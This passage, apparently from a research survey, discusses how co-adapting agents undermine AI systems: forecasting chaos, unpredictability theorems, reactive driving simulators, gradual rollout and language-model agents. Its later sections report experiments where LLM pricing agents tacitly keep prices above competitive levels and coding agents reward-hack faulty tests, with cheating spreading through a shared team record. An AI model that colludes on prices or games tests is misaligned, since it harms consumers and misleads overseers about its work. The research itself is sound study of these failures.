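In the simple example, the forecasts of eleven companies move ever further from the stable value. In Piliouras and Yu's model, each forecaster puts weights on several features of the data, and these weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The weights therefore cannot grow without bound, and instead jump around within their limits. Formally, "chaos" here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points, and the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

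In one of their simulations, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. Near that point, their formula multiplies small deviations by 1 − 4.2η(1+L), the same form as the multiplier for the Friday discount. With a learning rate of η = 0.05 and L = 14, the multiplier is −2.15, and the simulated weights were chaotic. They stayed chaotic when each forecaster had only a noisy estimate of how to improve. With smaller learning rates, the weights settled at 0.7.

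The chaos theorem covers forecasters that weigh two features, share one learning rate and use a particular learning rule. In the proof, all the forecasters start from the same model, so they always move together. The theorem guarantees only that chaotic starting points exist, and they could be rare.

A single forecaster with enough influence can also produce chaos, so the number of learners does not by itself determine whether chaos occurs. Adding funds increases their combined influence if each new fund brings new capital, but not if a fixed amount of capital is split among more funds. In the Friday example, twenty small companies that together place as many orders as nine large ones would have the same L as the nine.

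### What a stable mixture promises

A single stable model can be hard to find even if it exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just past the threshold ρ = 1, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can find such an equilibrium.

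Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by considering mixtures of models. They assume that every learner is no-regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed model approaches zero over time. Picking at random from a list of all the combinations of models deployed so far then gives an approximately stable mixture, and the approximation improves as the list grows. The result holds for any number of learners, however the data respond to them. It therefore covers cases that fail Narang and colleagues' condition, which becomes harder to satisfy as more learners join.

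Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret method for suitable losses. When the outcome always falls on the opposite side of one half from the prediction, the predictions approach one half instead of jumping between 0 and 1, and the squared error falls from 1 to about a quarter. The method also works for the eleven companies. If each agent forecasts the average of all past discounts, a deviation of €1 becomes −€3.30, €3.80, −€1.64, €0.12 and then €0.02. The chaos theorem does not apply, because the steps shrink as the record being averaged grows.

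Smaller steps mean the purchasing agent will take a very long time to detect a later change in the sellers' tactics. After 100 weeks, a new discount moves such an average by only about 1%.

Even when the mixture over the whole history is stable, the individual models may keep changing. The test also compares models only on the data that occurred, so it doesn't account for how other agents would have responded to a different model. Suppose the purchasing agent always bids €95 and the sellers have learned to refuse anything less. Against those sellers, €95 is the best bid, so the purchasing agent has no regret. But if it had consistently bid €80, some sellers might have learned to accept that.

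A stable result isn't necessarily a good one, either. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, a stable solution has the highest possible loss. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar failure among restaurant booking systems. Customers' systems make extra reservations to be sure of a table, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though each system does well by its own measure. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the danger that a new system will move everyone into a worse arrangement of this kind.

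### Does success undermine itself?

Trivedi and colleagues also claim that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other agents adapt and make those patterns disappear. They call this the self-undermining property. Formally, a policy has this property if the change that would most improve its performance in training worsens its performance in deployment.

The Friday discount can illustrate this too, with different numbers. Suppose that before deployment, sellers took €10 off every crate on Fridays. The purchasing agent moves a share x of its orders to Friday, and the sellers respond by cutting the discount to €10 × (1 − x). Averaged over all its orders, the agent's saving per crate is

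- 10x according to the historical data, and
- 10x(1 − x) in deployment.

If the agent moves every order to Friday, the discount vanishes and it saves nothing, although the historical data predicted a saving of €10 per crate. The best choice is to move half the orders, which saves €2.50 per crate. Up to that point, moving more orders increases the saving, but by less than the data predicted. The self-undermining property appears only beyond that point, where moving more orders reduces the saving.

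The general argument splits the effect of a policy change into two parts. One is the direct effect, with the other agents' behaviour held fixed, and the other is the effect of their responses. At x = 0.75, moving more orders to Friday has a direct effect of +2.5 (in euros per unit of x), but the sellers' response contributes −7.5, for a total of −5. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the property appears under four assumptions:

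1. The other agents respond optimally to the policy.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
3. The policy would keep improving in deployment if they did not respond.
4. Their adaptations hurt the deployed system.

Other agents' responses must also be strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the argument depends on how often they hold. Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because deeper exploitation gives others a stronger reason to adapt. A more capable buyer might also foresee the sellers' response and stop at half, but Trivedi and colleagues doubt that any system could predict such responses well enough.

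### Partners whose adaptation helps

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful, because other agents often gain by making a system work better. Suppose sellers respond to predictable Friday orders by packing the crates in advance, and pass on some of the savings by raising the discount to €10 × (1 + 0.2x). The agent that moves all its orders to Friday now saves €12 per crate, compared with the €10 expected from the historical data. The sellers' response is still an endogenous shift, but the gap between training and deployment is −€2.

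Partners that learn could also repair some of the failures that fixed partners cause. In Overcooked, the counterclockwise partner shared the self-play agent's reward, so if it could have learned, it would have had an incentive to switch direction. The score could then have recovered, although the self-play agent would have been no more robust.

Trivedi and colleagues list many cases of people adapting to software, and some of these fit the fourth assumption poorly. They cite research in which autocomplete led people to use the suggested phrases and write with less variety. Less varied writing is a loss, but it is easier to predict, so the software's accuracy should improve. They also cite evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, which harms them if the device fails but does not make its directions worse.

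A score can also rise while a problem goes unnoticed. In another of their scenarios, radiologists who work with a diagnostic AI get out of practice and catch fewer of its errors. The AI then learns from their approval, so the two would agree more often while the errors remained. Some agents may also adapt in ways that help each other but harm a third party, as when language-model pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

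Even when others adapt to a system in helpful ways, their adaptation can make later changes to it riskier. Sellers who pack crates for Friday have adapted to one version of the purchasing agent. If an update makes it order on Tuesdays, the crates will not be ready, and the new version may do worse than the old one even if it is better in every test.

In a mixed-motive setting, the same seller can adapt in ways that help the buyer and in ways that hurt it. Both sides may gain if the seller learns when the buyer orders, but only the seller gains if it learns the highest price the buyer will pay. Whether learning co-players make a system's task harder therefore depends on what they learn and whether they benefit from the system's success.

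### Slower updates and trading halts

In the Friday example, agents can reduce overshooting by updating more cautiously. With λ = 0.3, if the agents move all the way to the latest discount each week, forecasts settle only when there are at most three companies. That limit rises to nine companies if they move half the way, and to 63 if they move a tenth of the way.

But one company cannot stop the swings alone. If one of the eleven moves only a tenth of the way while the others still move half, deviations grow by about 2% a week. The swings die out only if a second company slows down too. Each company would prefer that the others slow down, because a slow agent is late to notice real changes in the discount.

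Having the agents take turns updating would work better than having them all slow down, because the instability comes from many agents correcting the same error at once. If only one agent updated at a time, and sellers adjusted the discount before the next agent updated, the forecasts in this example would settle no matter how many companies there were.

*Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) proposes a method for cases where nobody knows in advance how strongly the data will respond. The method estimates the response during retraining, then adjusts the learners' loss functions until retraining converges. In tests on forecasting, oil production and ride-share pricing, it converged faster and gave lower losses than five other methods. However, its guarantee, like the other stability conditions,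 applies to all the learners together, and the purchasing agent's developers control only one.

Smaller adjustments slow self-reinforcing feedback but do not stop it. If the book's price had moved a tenth of the way towards its new level in each cycle, it would have doubled about every 26 days instead of every three, but it would still have grown without limit. The slower growth would have given the sellers more time to notice. A maximum price would have stopped the price rise.

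Markets can also interrupt feedback by halting trading. The safeguard in the flash crash was designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to push the E-mini price outside a set range. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction. CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but one event isn't enough to establish what would have happened without the pause.

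The pause applied only to the E-mini. While its price was recovering, some individual shares continued to fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Regulators and exchanges then introduced halts for individual shares on all US stock markets. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), these halts stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

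A pause helps only if something changes before trading resumes. In the E-mini market, people and programs that had withdrawn could place new orders, but the two booksellers' rules would have continued from the price where they stopped. The purchasing agent has no exchange to halt its market. Its company could suspend its purchases whenever prices rose by 10% in a day, but a rival that discovered this limit could bid prices up to trigger the suspension and buy the crates while the agent waited.

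## Why co-players are hard to simulate before deployment

Price limits and trading halts contain the damage once a system is in use. Developers could find the same problems earlier if they could reproduce the system's future co-players in a simulator. The purchasing agent's developers would struggle to do this because the sellers' agents belong to other firms, which keep their code and records private. The versions that the purchasing agent will face next year also do not exist yet, and they may be more capable than anything available for training.

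The developers could overcome some of these obstacles by buying a seller's agent, if it is a commercial product, or by agreeing with the other firm to exchange copies with the private data removed. But each firm has a reason to refuse an exchange, because a copy would let the other side practise against its agent, as researchers did with KataGo. Firms may also deliberately make their agents hard to predict, because a predictable negotiator is easy to exploit.

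The sellers may be hard to simulate even with unlimited computing power and complete records of what they have done. Game theorists have proved that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot all learn to predict one another from the moves they see.

### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Foster and Young begin *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* with the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is a dollar, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can then predict the other's next move, but both can know its probability, which is all that Foster and Young require.

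They then replace the dollar with snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and in the opposite case a bag of chips. The game takes place once a day, and neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and it is B's turn for tails:

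1. A expects tails and therefore plays tails, to match.
2. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads.
3. A's prediction was wrong, because it led to an action that B could anticipate.

The same thing happens whenever the players' predictions lead both of them to a definite move, because one of them would always gain by switching. Both can predict well only if at least one randomises, but a rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected value.

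An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose B values the chips at 1 and the coke at 1.1, and loses 1 by paying for either of A's snacks. If B thinks A will play heads with probability p, heads is worth 1 − 2p to B and tails 2.1p − 1. These are equal only if p is 20/41, or about 0.488. If B's forecast is 0.48, heads is worth more, so B plays it for certain.

B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After any number of days, only finitely many sequences of moves are possible, so B has only finitely many possible forecasts. If B's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, there is zero probability that any of these forecasts makes B exactly indifferent. The same holds for A, so every day at least one player predicts badly.

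This version assumes that the players care only about today's snack, a case that the economist James Jordan had already analysed. Players who plan ahead might settle into a predictable pattern without randomising, and Foster and Young had to rule that out. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Each player can secure an average of about zero by tossing a fair coin every day.
2. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so if both predict well, neither can expect much more than zero.
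3. If one player's next move became predictable, the other could win that day and toss coins afterwards, which would bring in more than that. Both players must therefore randomise, for many days in a row.
4. This again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

### What the theorem covers

The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their moves. Before play begins, each payoff receives a small random change. The players know the distribution of these changes but see only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, value the future less than the present, and learn only from observed moves. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecast probabilities goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. If the payoff changes are small enough, then for almost every draw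 it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

The result holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning. Since its players already reason perfectly, greater capability would not help them.

The main theorem covers only part of what the purchasing agent does. Haggling over the €110 crate has many equilibria in which nobody randomises, such as both sides expecting a price of €85, and the theorem doesn't rule out two agents learning to predict those. Quality checks are closer to matching pennies. If the buyer can pay to inspect a delivery and the seller can secretly pack too few parts, the buyer wants to inspect only when the seller cheats, while the seller wants to cheat only when the buyer doesn't inspect. Foster and Young extend their theorem to games of this kind, including ones that are not zero-sum. They also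 show that for any finite game, failure has a positive probability if the random changes to the payoffs follow a normal distribution. Such changes can be large enough to turn one game into another, but changes that large may be very unlikely.

The theorem also assumes perfect rationality, which excludes even a player who sometimes picks the worse of two moves when their payoffs differ by a hundredth of a cent. Such a player's probabilities may be easy to learn, and many software agents choose partly at random in this way. The theorem also doesn't apply if the developer can read the seller's code or knows its costs.

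### Beliefs that contain a grain of truth

Foster and Young contrast their theorem with a positive result published in 1993 by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In the 1993 setting, each player starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might use over the whole repeated game. The players will learn to predict one another if these beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a "grain of truth". For the purchasing agent, the condition would mean that the developers' list of possibilities includes the real sellers, with all their ways of learning.

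John Nachbar, another economist, objected that this condition is very hard to satisfy. In the snack game, suppose each player believes that the other tosses a biased coin and tries to learn the bias. Whatever the current estimate, one move almost always looks slightly better, so each player picks that move instead of tossing a coin. Neither considered that the other might play this way. If the players widen their beliefs to include opponents who reason as they do, their own best responses change, and the wider beliefs may not include the new responses.

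*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that avoids this regress. The class contains every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the class. The construction depends on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including those that also use the oracle.

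*Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that a device can predict the output of programs that consult it if it is allowed to answer at random. Without randomness, a program could request a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite. If the device predicts 1 half the time and 0 half the time, this program also outputs each half the time, and there is no contradiction.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with suitable beliefs over this class approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose payoffs they know. If they don't know the game, the result holds for players who use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which assumes both unknown payoffs and strictly optimal play. The new strategies are only "limit-computable", which means a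 program can approximate them ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment. The construction therefore shows that consistent beliefs about other learners are possible, but it doesn't give developers a usable simulator.

Average behaviour can be regular even when individual moves are unpredictable. In a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing each move as often as it has so far, and plays the best response. Foster and Young note that in games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium, although the players need not learn to predict each other. An outside observer could accurately predict the long-run share of heads. Similarly, the purchasing agent's developers may be able to estimate how many deliveries will be short without knowing which ones. That is enough to forecast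 average costs, but not to find a rare weakness that a seller could trigger on purpose.

### Searching for failures without building the co-player

Developers may not need to simulate a co-player in full to prepare for it. Ordinary adversarial training requires a complete input on which the system fails, such as the finished games in the attacks on KataGo. For the purchasing agent, that could mean writing a whole seller's program. Relaxed adversarial training replaces the complete input with a description:

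1. An adversary describes a kind of situation, for example "the seller has found the buyer's price limit in a leaked file and is hiding this".
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, estimates how likely the system is to do something unacceptable in a situation that fits the description.
3. Training changes the system so that this estimate falls.

Nobody has to produce the leaked file or the seller. The method works only as well as the overseer's estimates, though.

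Khan argues that other agents make this search harder in two ways. The first is that the search space is larger, because the adversary must search over states of the world jointly with the behaviour of co-players. Training with a population of varied players helps, but Khan thinks it works mostly where strategies have an orderly structure, as in games of skill. Size is less of a problem when the adversary searches over descriptions instead of complete inputs, because a description such as "a seller that refuses every bid below €95" covers a vast number of strategies that all call for much the same response.

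Khan also argues that simulated co-players may be unrealistic. Developers have long experience of how people behave, but little evidence to draw on when they invent plausible behaviour for rival AI systems of similar ability. An adversary rewarded for the system's failures will also tend to produce completely uncooperative co-players, which may be nothing like the ones in deployment. The robot that always parks across the corridor is an extreme case. Knott and colleagues point out that even a restricted adversary may still not resemble real people.

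Training against unrealistically hostile sellers can teach the buyer to overbid. If the adversary always plays a seller that refuses anything below €109, the buyer learns to bid €109 and earns €1 per crate. It could have earned an average of €21 per crate by bidding €80 against the sellers in its original training.

This objection is weaker when an action is unacceptable whoever the co-player is. The purchasing agent should never pay €150 for a €110 crate or reveal its owner's passwords, so even an unrealistically hostile seller is a good test of both. Khan's argument applies mainly to decisions where the right choice depends on the other side, such as whether to concede another €5.

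### Replaying the past or simulating reactions

A simpler way to represent co-players is to record what they did and play it back. Traders do this when they backtest a strategy on historical prices, usually assuming that their own trades would have barely affected those prices. A backtest of the selling program in the 2010 flash crash, for instance, would have used the recorded trading volume and left out how the program's own sales changed that volume.

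Researchers have measured the effects of this choice most thoroughly in simulated driving. A widely used framework, nuPlan, includes about 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan's two kinds of simulated road user. "Log-replay" agents repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does. "Reactive" cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration mainly from the distance and speed of the car in front. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow the recording, because their often uncooperative behaviour is hard to model.

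Replay is almost perfectly realistic as long as the test car does what the human driver did. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses it in training because its reward compares the car's path with the human's. If the other cars reacted to the test car, the human's path would no longer be a sound reference.

If the test car brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the recorded car behind keeps its speed and drives into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 scenarios in which a test car departs from the recording in a reasonable way. Replaying the other vehicles caused a collision in 83% of them, and in 98% a vehicle came within half a second of a collision. The scenarios were selected for potential conflicts, so these figures apply to difficult traffic and don't measure how often replay fails overall.

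*CaRL* (2025) compares driving scores in replayed and reactive traffic, on a scale from 0 to 100 that covers safety, progress and comfort. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with reactive traffic. CaRL's own system, which uses reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 and 90.6. The recorded human path dropped from 93.5 to 80.3. Since a human drove that path among real cars, most of this drop probably reflects unrealistic traffic rather than bad driving.

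Researchers have therefore begun to replace the formula with neural networks trained on recordings. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested the same driving systems with both kinds of reactive traffic. Their scores on a set of hard scenarios include these:

| What controlled the test car | Traffic from the formula | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and a learned forecast) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
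| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two rule-based systems lead with one kind of traffic and trail with the other, but on a random sample of scenarios they led with both. The improved score for the human path suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic, but the design also favours that path, because only the cars that interact most with the test car react to it and the rest still follow the recording.

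Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, tested 14 driving systems with a different learned traffic model and found that nearly all the scores fell. Like Peng and colleagues, they found that rule-based systems do worse in hard, interactive scenarios, but they did not find that learned systems generally improve. Many systems did improve at turns and lane changes, because cars that follow the formula ignore vehicles in the next lane. In the most extreme scenarios, the learned systems failed abruptly, while the rule-based ones still managed basic driving reasonably well.

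These differences may come partly from the scoring. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), some of the rules reward a car for staying close to the human's path, which gets harder as the other cars react more.

Training with reactive traffic isn't always better than training with replayed traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), reactive traffic improved results by more than 23% over the first second of driving. Replayed traffic gave better results between four and six seconds, especially when the car revised its plan every half second. An even mixture of the two was the most reliable.

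A learned simulator is also subject to distributional shift. Zhang and colleagues point out that the further the test car strays from the recording, the less the situation resembles the traffic model's training data. Popular tests of realism can hide this problem because the same model controls every car, including the one under test, and can coordinate them all to avoid collisions. It can't do that when another company's software drives one of the cars.

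The simulated drivers in these experiments react but do not learn. If real drivers discovered that a robot car always gives way, they might cut in front of it more often. The experiments show that replacing fixed recordings with reactive drivers can change scores by ten points or more and reverse rankings, but they do not measure the further effect of learning.

### Would more capable models solve the problem?

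Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that other agents only make prediction harder. On this view, replacing P(s'|s,a) with P_π(s'|s,a) adds variables but does not change the kind of problem, and a sufficiently capable model could learn how other agents will respond and plan for it. Image recognition, protein folding and game-playing also looked intractable until larger systems and better designs succeeded.

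They reply in part that nobody has data on what happens when a new system operates on a large scale among agents who know about it, and that data from before deployment cannot include the system's influence. This is true, but forecasters often manage without data on the exact event. The purchasing agent's developers could extrapolate from similar products and small trials, and Trivedi and colleagues themselves think developers can foresee what kinds of adaptation will occur.

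Another argument appeals to reflexivity, meaning that a forecast can change what it describes, as in performative prediction. In financial markets, traders who exploit a predictable pattern remove it, and people who hear that an epidemic will grow may stay at home. But a forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. In the Friday discount example, one performatively stable forecast was exactly right even though the agents' forecasts affected the discount. Reflexivity rules out a definite forecast only if someone would gain by falsifying any forecast that was made, as in matching pennies. Sellers have that kind of reason to hide their lowest price, but not their opening hours.

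Their remaining argument is that the number of joint behaviours grows too fast to model, because people's beliefs vary, institutions follow complicated procedures and algorithms have opaque objectives. Modellers usually simplify by treating the other agents as fixed, but that is the assumption in dispute. This is the weakest of their arguments, because Go programs play extremely well even though no computer could enumerate every possible game. Still, these programs have lost to adversaries trained to beat them, which shows how many situations a strong program can fail to handle.

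Other agents become more capable too. If the buyer and the seller both upgrade, the buyer has to predict a seller that is also better at predicting. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* illustrates this with simulated agents that compete for a resource. A few agents that predicted the future did better than a crowd of simpler ones. But among many other predictors, the agents that predicted more consumed less of the resource, and even a little prediction made the group unlikely to stabilize. The model was inspired by biology, so its results may not apply to negotiation. Foster and Young's theorem is stronger evidence because its players have no limits on their reasoning.

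Trivedi and colleagues also mention research in which language models retaliated too harshly in repeated games and failed to coordinate. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the research cannot show that the failures persist as models improve.

Scale should therefore help a great deal with some of the obstacles, such as imitating a known seller from its records, but much less with simulating an equally capable opponent that has secret payoffs and gains from being unpredictable. A simulation can still be useful without predicting what that opponent will do, as long as it covers a range of plausible responses, including those that would change what the buyer ought to do.

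### Testing against counterparts that adapt

Trivedi and colleagues describe a test as a distribution of interactions, D, and a rule for scoring the system's behaviour. In a static test, D is the same for every system tested. In a dynamic test, it becomes D_π, which depends on the system's policy π because the other participants update their policies in response. Adding scenarios to a static test does not make it dynamic, because D still does not depend on π.

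Suppose the developers of the purchasing agent compare two versions, one that always bids €80 for the €110 crate and one that always bids €95. In a static test with the original sellers, the low bidder earns an average of €21 per crate and the high bidder €13.50. In a dynamic test, the sellers learn to hold out against the low bidder, so its chance of success starts at 70% and falls by 6 percentage points a week. The low bidder still earns more than the high bidder in a nine-week test, with an average of €13.80, but earns less in a ten-week test, with an average of €12.90. If the sellers learn twice as fast, it earns less than the high bidder even in a six-week test.

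The result of a dynamic test can thus depend on choices that a static test never requires. Trivedi and colleagues set four requirements:

- The counterparts must adapt strategically instead of changing at random, and their learning rules should match those in deployment.
- The developers must decide how deeply the participants model one another. A seller may model a buyer that is modelling the seller, and any practical test has to stop somewhere.
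- They must specify the equilibrium that the score is meant to describe. In the example, the tenth week captures a market that is still changing.
- Scores must be comparable across runs, systems and groups of counterparts.

No current approach appears to meet all the requirements for simulating co-players before deployment. Simulated societies such as Melting Pot and Concordia let a system interact with many agents, but those agents may not respond as real ones would. Developers can instead invite people back for repeated sessions, though a few sessions may not resemble months of use. Adversaries can learn between attempts, but most adversarial testing still takes place once or in batches. Developers can also reweight a deployed system's records to estimate how a different system would have performed. Extending that method to counterparts that would have reacted differently is an open problem.

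### Gradual deployment

When developers can't simulate co-players well, they can let the real ones react while little is at stake. The purchasing agent's company could give the agent 1% of its orders, watch how the sellers respond, and increase the agent's share in stages. As Knott and colleagues note, developers can never have the true distribution of inputs in advance, but a gradual rollout lets them observe part of it at each stage.

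Other agents may adapt too little during a small trial for it to be informative. A pricing trick that would earn a seller €20,000 a year once the agent handles every order would earn only €200 a year during a 1% trial, so the seller has little reason to look for it. The developers should expect some attacks to begin only after the rollout has grown, and could pay testers to search for them sooner.

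Some problems do have warning signs. In the Friday example, the swings in the forecasts died out slowly with nine companies and grew with eleven. Someone who measured how long the swings lasted could have stopped the rollout at nine, though this would have required monitoring the whole market.

Other changes are harder to catch in time because a market may shift suddenly once enough participants adopt a new habit. Trivedi and colleagues warn that habits and infrastructure can make a bad equilibrium difficult or impossible to leave. Withdrawing the purchasing agent would not undo what the sellers had learned from it.

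The stages must also be long enough for slow reactions to appear. AI systems can change within days, while people and institutions may take weeks to years. A two-week trial could show how the sellers' programs respond, but not how the sellers will rewrite their contracts. If a large seller replaces its agent after the last stage, the earlier evidence may no longer apply, and the company may have to reduce the purchasing agent's share of orders and test it again.

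## Language-model agents among other agents

Most of the trained agents described so far learned a single game from scratch. A language-model agent is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, which includes haggling, bluffing, office politics and textbook game theory. Fewer co-players should therefore be completely unfamiliar to it than to an Overcooked agent trained only with its own copy. It can also adjust to a new co-player during a conversation, without retraining.

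Both abilities are evidence against the claim that other agents make distributional shift harder, but neither disproves it. Trivedi and colleagues point out that even very broad training is static. A model learns from a fixed collection of text and then from a reward model that its developers have frozen, and neither changes in response to what the model does. If the sellers' agents also run on language models, they can adjust as quickly as the purchasing agent, which makes them learning agents even if nobody updates their weights.

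### How one agent's output becomes another's input

We can write a language model's policy as π_w(a|c), where w is the model's weights and c is its context, all the text it reads before acting, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes and documents. When the buyer sends a message m, the seller's context becomes c + m, and its next action a comes from π_w(a|c + m). The seller's reply then joins the buyer's context. Each agent writes part of the text that the other acts on, so both agents' behaviour can change with every message even though their weights stay the same.

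These changes happen at different speeds. Context changes within seconds and usually disappears when the conversation ends. Shared memory, such as a file of notes on past negotiations, can last for months and reach agents that took no part in the exchange. A model update takes longer, but it changes w for every agent that runs on the model. If the purchasing agent mentions that it is in a hurry, the seller's agent can raise its price in the next message. It can also record, in notes that a hundred other sellers' agents read, that this buyer gives way under time pressure. If the model's developer trains on the transcripts, next year's model may learn the same thing.

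Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that reusing outputs as inputs can magnify small deviations, because a model may treat an instruction or a bias in another model's output as legitimate input. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, who simulated office workflows run by several agents, recorded a case of this kind:

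1. In a meeting, a finance manager expresses a personal inclination to support an 18% discount. The pricing committee has not approved it.
2. A later summary leaves out that limitation.
3. The customer database then records the request as reviewed.
4. The final email tells the customer that the discount has approval.

In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or only submitted it for approval. Every message in these chains is ordinary business English, so a filter for strange inputs would not flag any of them. But longer chains can also correct mistakes. Errors appeared during handoffs in 96 runs, and the workflow caught 60 of them before they reached the customer.

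### High prices without an agreement

In pricing experiments, agents can influence each other only through the prices they set, which makes adaptation in context easier to study. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion to collude, retaliate or avoid price wars, and no mention that the rival was a computer program.

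Under both versions of the instructions, prices consistently ended above the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Prices ended higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

In three runs as the only seller, GPT-4 came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds. A developer who tested only a lone agent would have seen that it set prices well, but would not have learned how two such agents would behave.

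To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by keeping their own prices lower for several rounds, which would make undercutting less attractive.

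The tendency has persisted despite large improvements in the models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the median price was 1.72, which is 17% above the competitive price of 1.47. A monopolist that controlled both sellers would have charged 1.92. If the purchasing agent had trained with sellers who charged €85 for the €110 crate, the same 17% increase would raise the price to about €99.50 and cut the buyer's gain from €25 to about €10.50. The sellers could cause this change by adjusting to each other, without learning anything about the buyer.

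Language-model agents do not always keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examines a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost there. Language-model agents could keep prices high if they set a new price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and updated a mixture of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

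When agents with different set-ups were paired, their prices sometimes kept moving instead of settling. One agent kept returning to a high price, and the other repeatedly undercut it to win the customers, while both prices stayed above cost. Language-model agents' profits also depended on how fast their opponents learned. Simple algorithms that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price when they played each other. Language-model agents adapted much faster and profited while these algorithms were still learning. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that could work out what every possible price would have earned.

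The purchasing agent's developers would therefore need to know what history each seller's agent receives, how often it updates its prices, and whom it competes with, as well as which model the sellers use.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

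In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. The table below shows the main results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
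|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team with an empty record, without that sentence | 6% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| As above, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| With a cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance, which the lone agents had not received, rather than to being in a team. Without the sentence, agents in teams cheated about as rarely as agents working alone.

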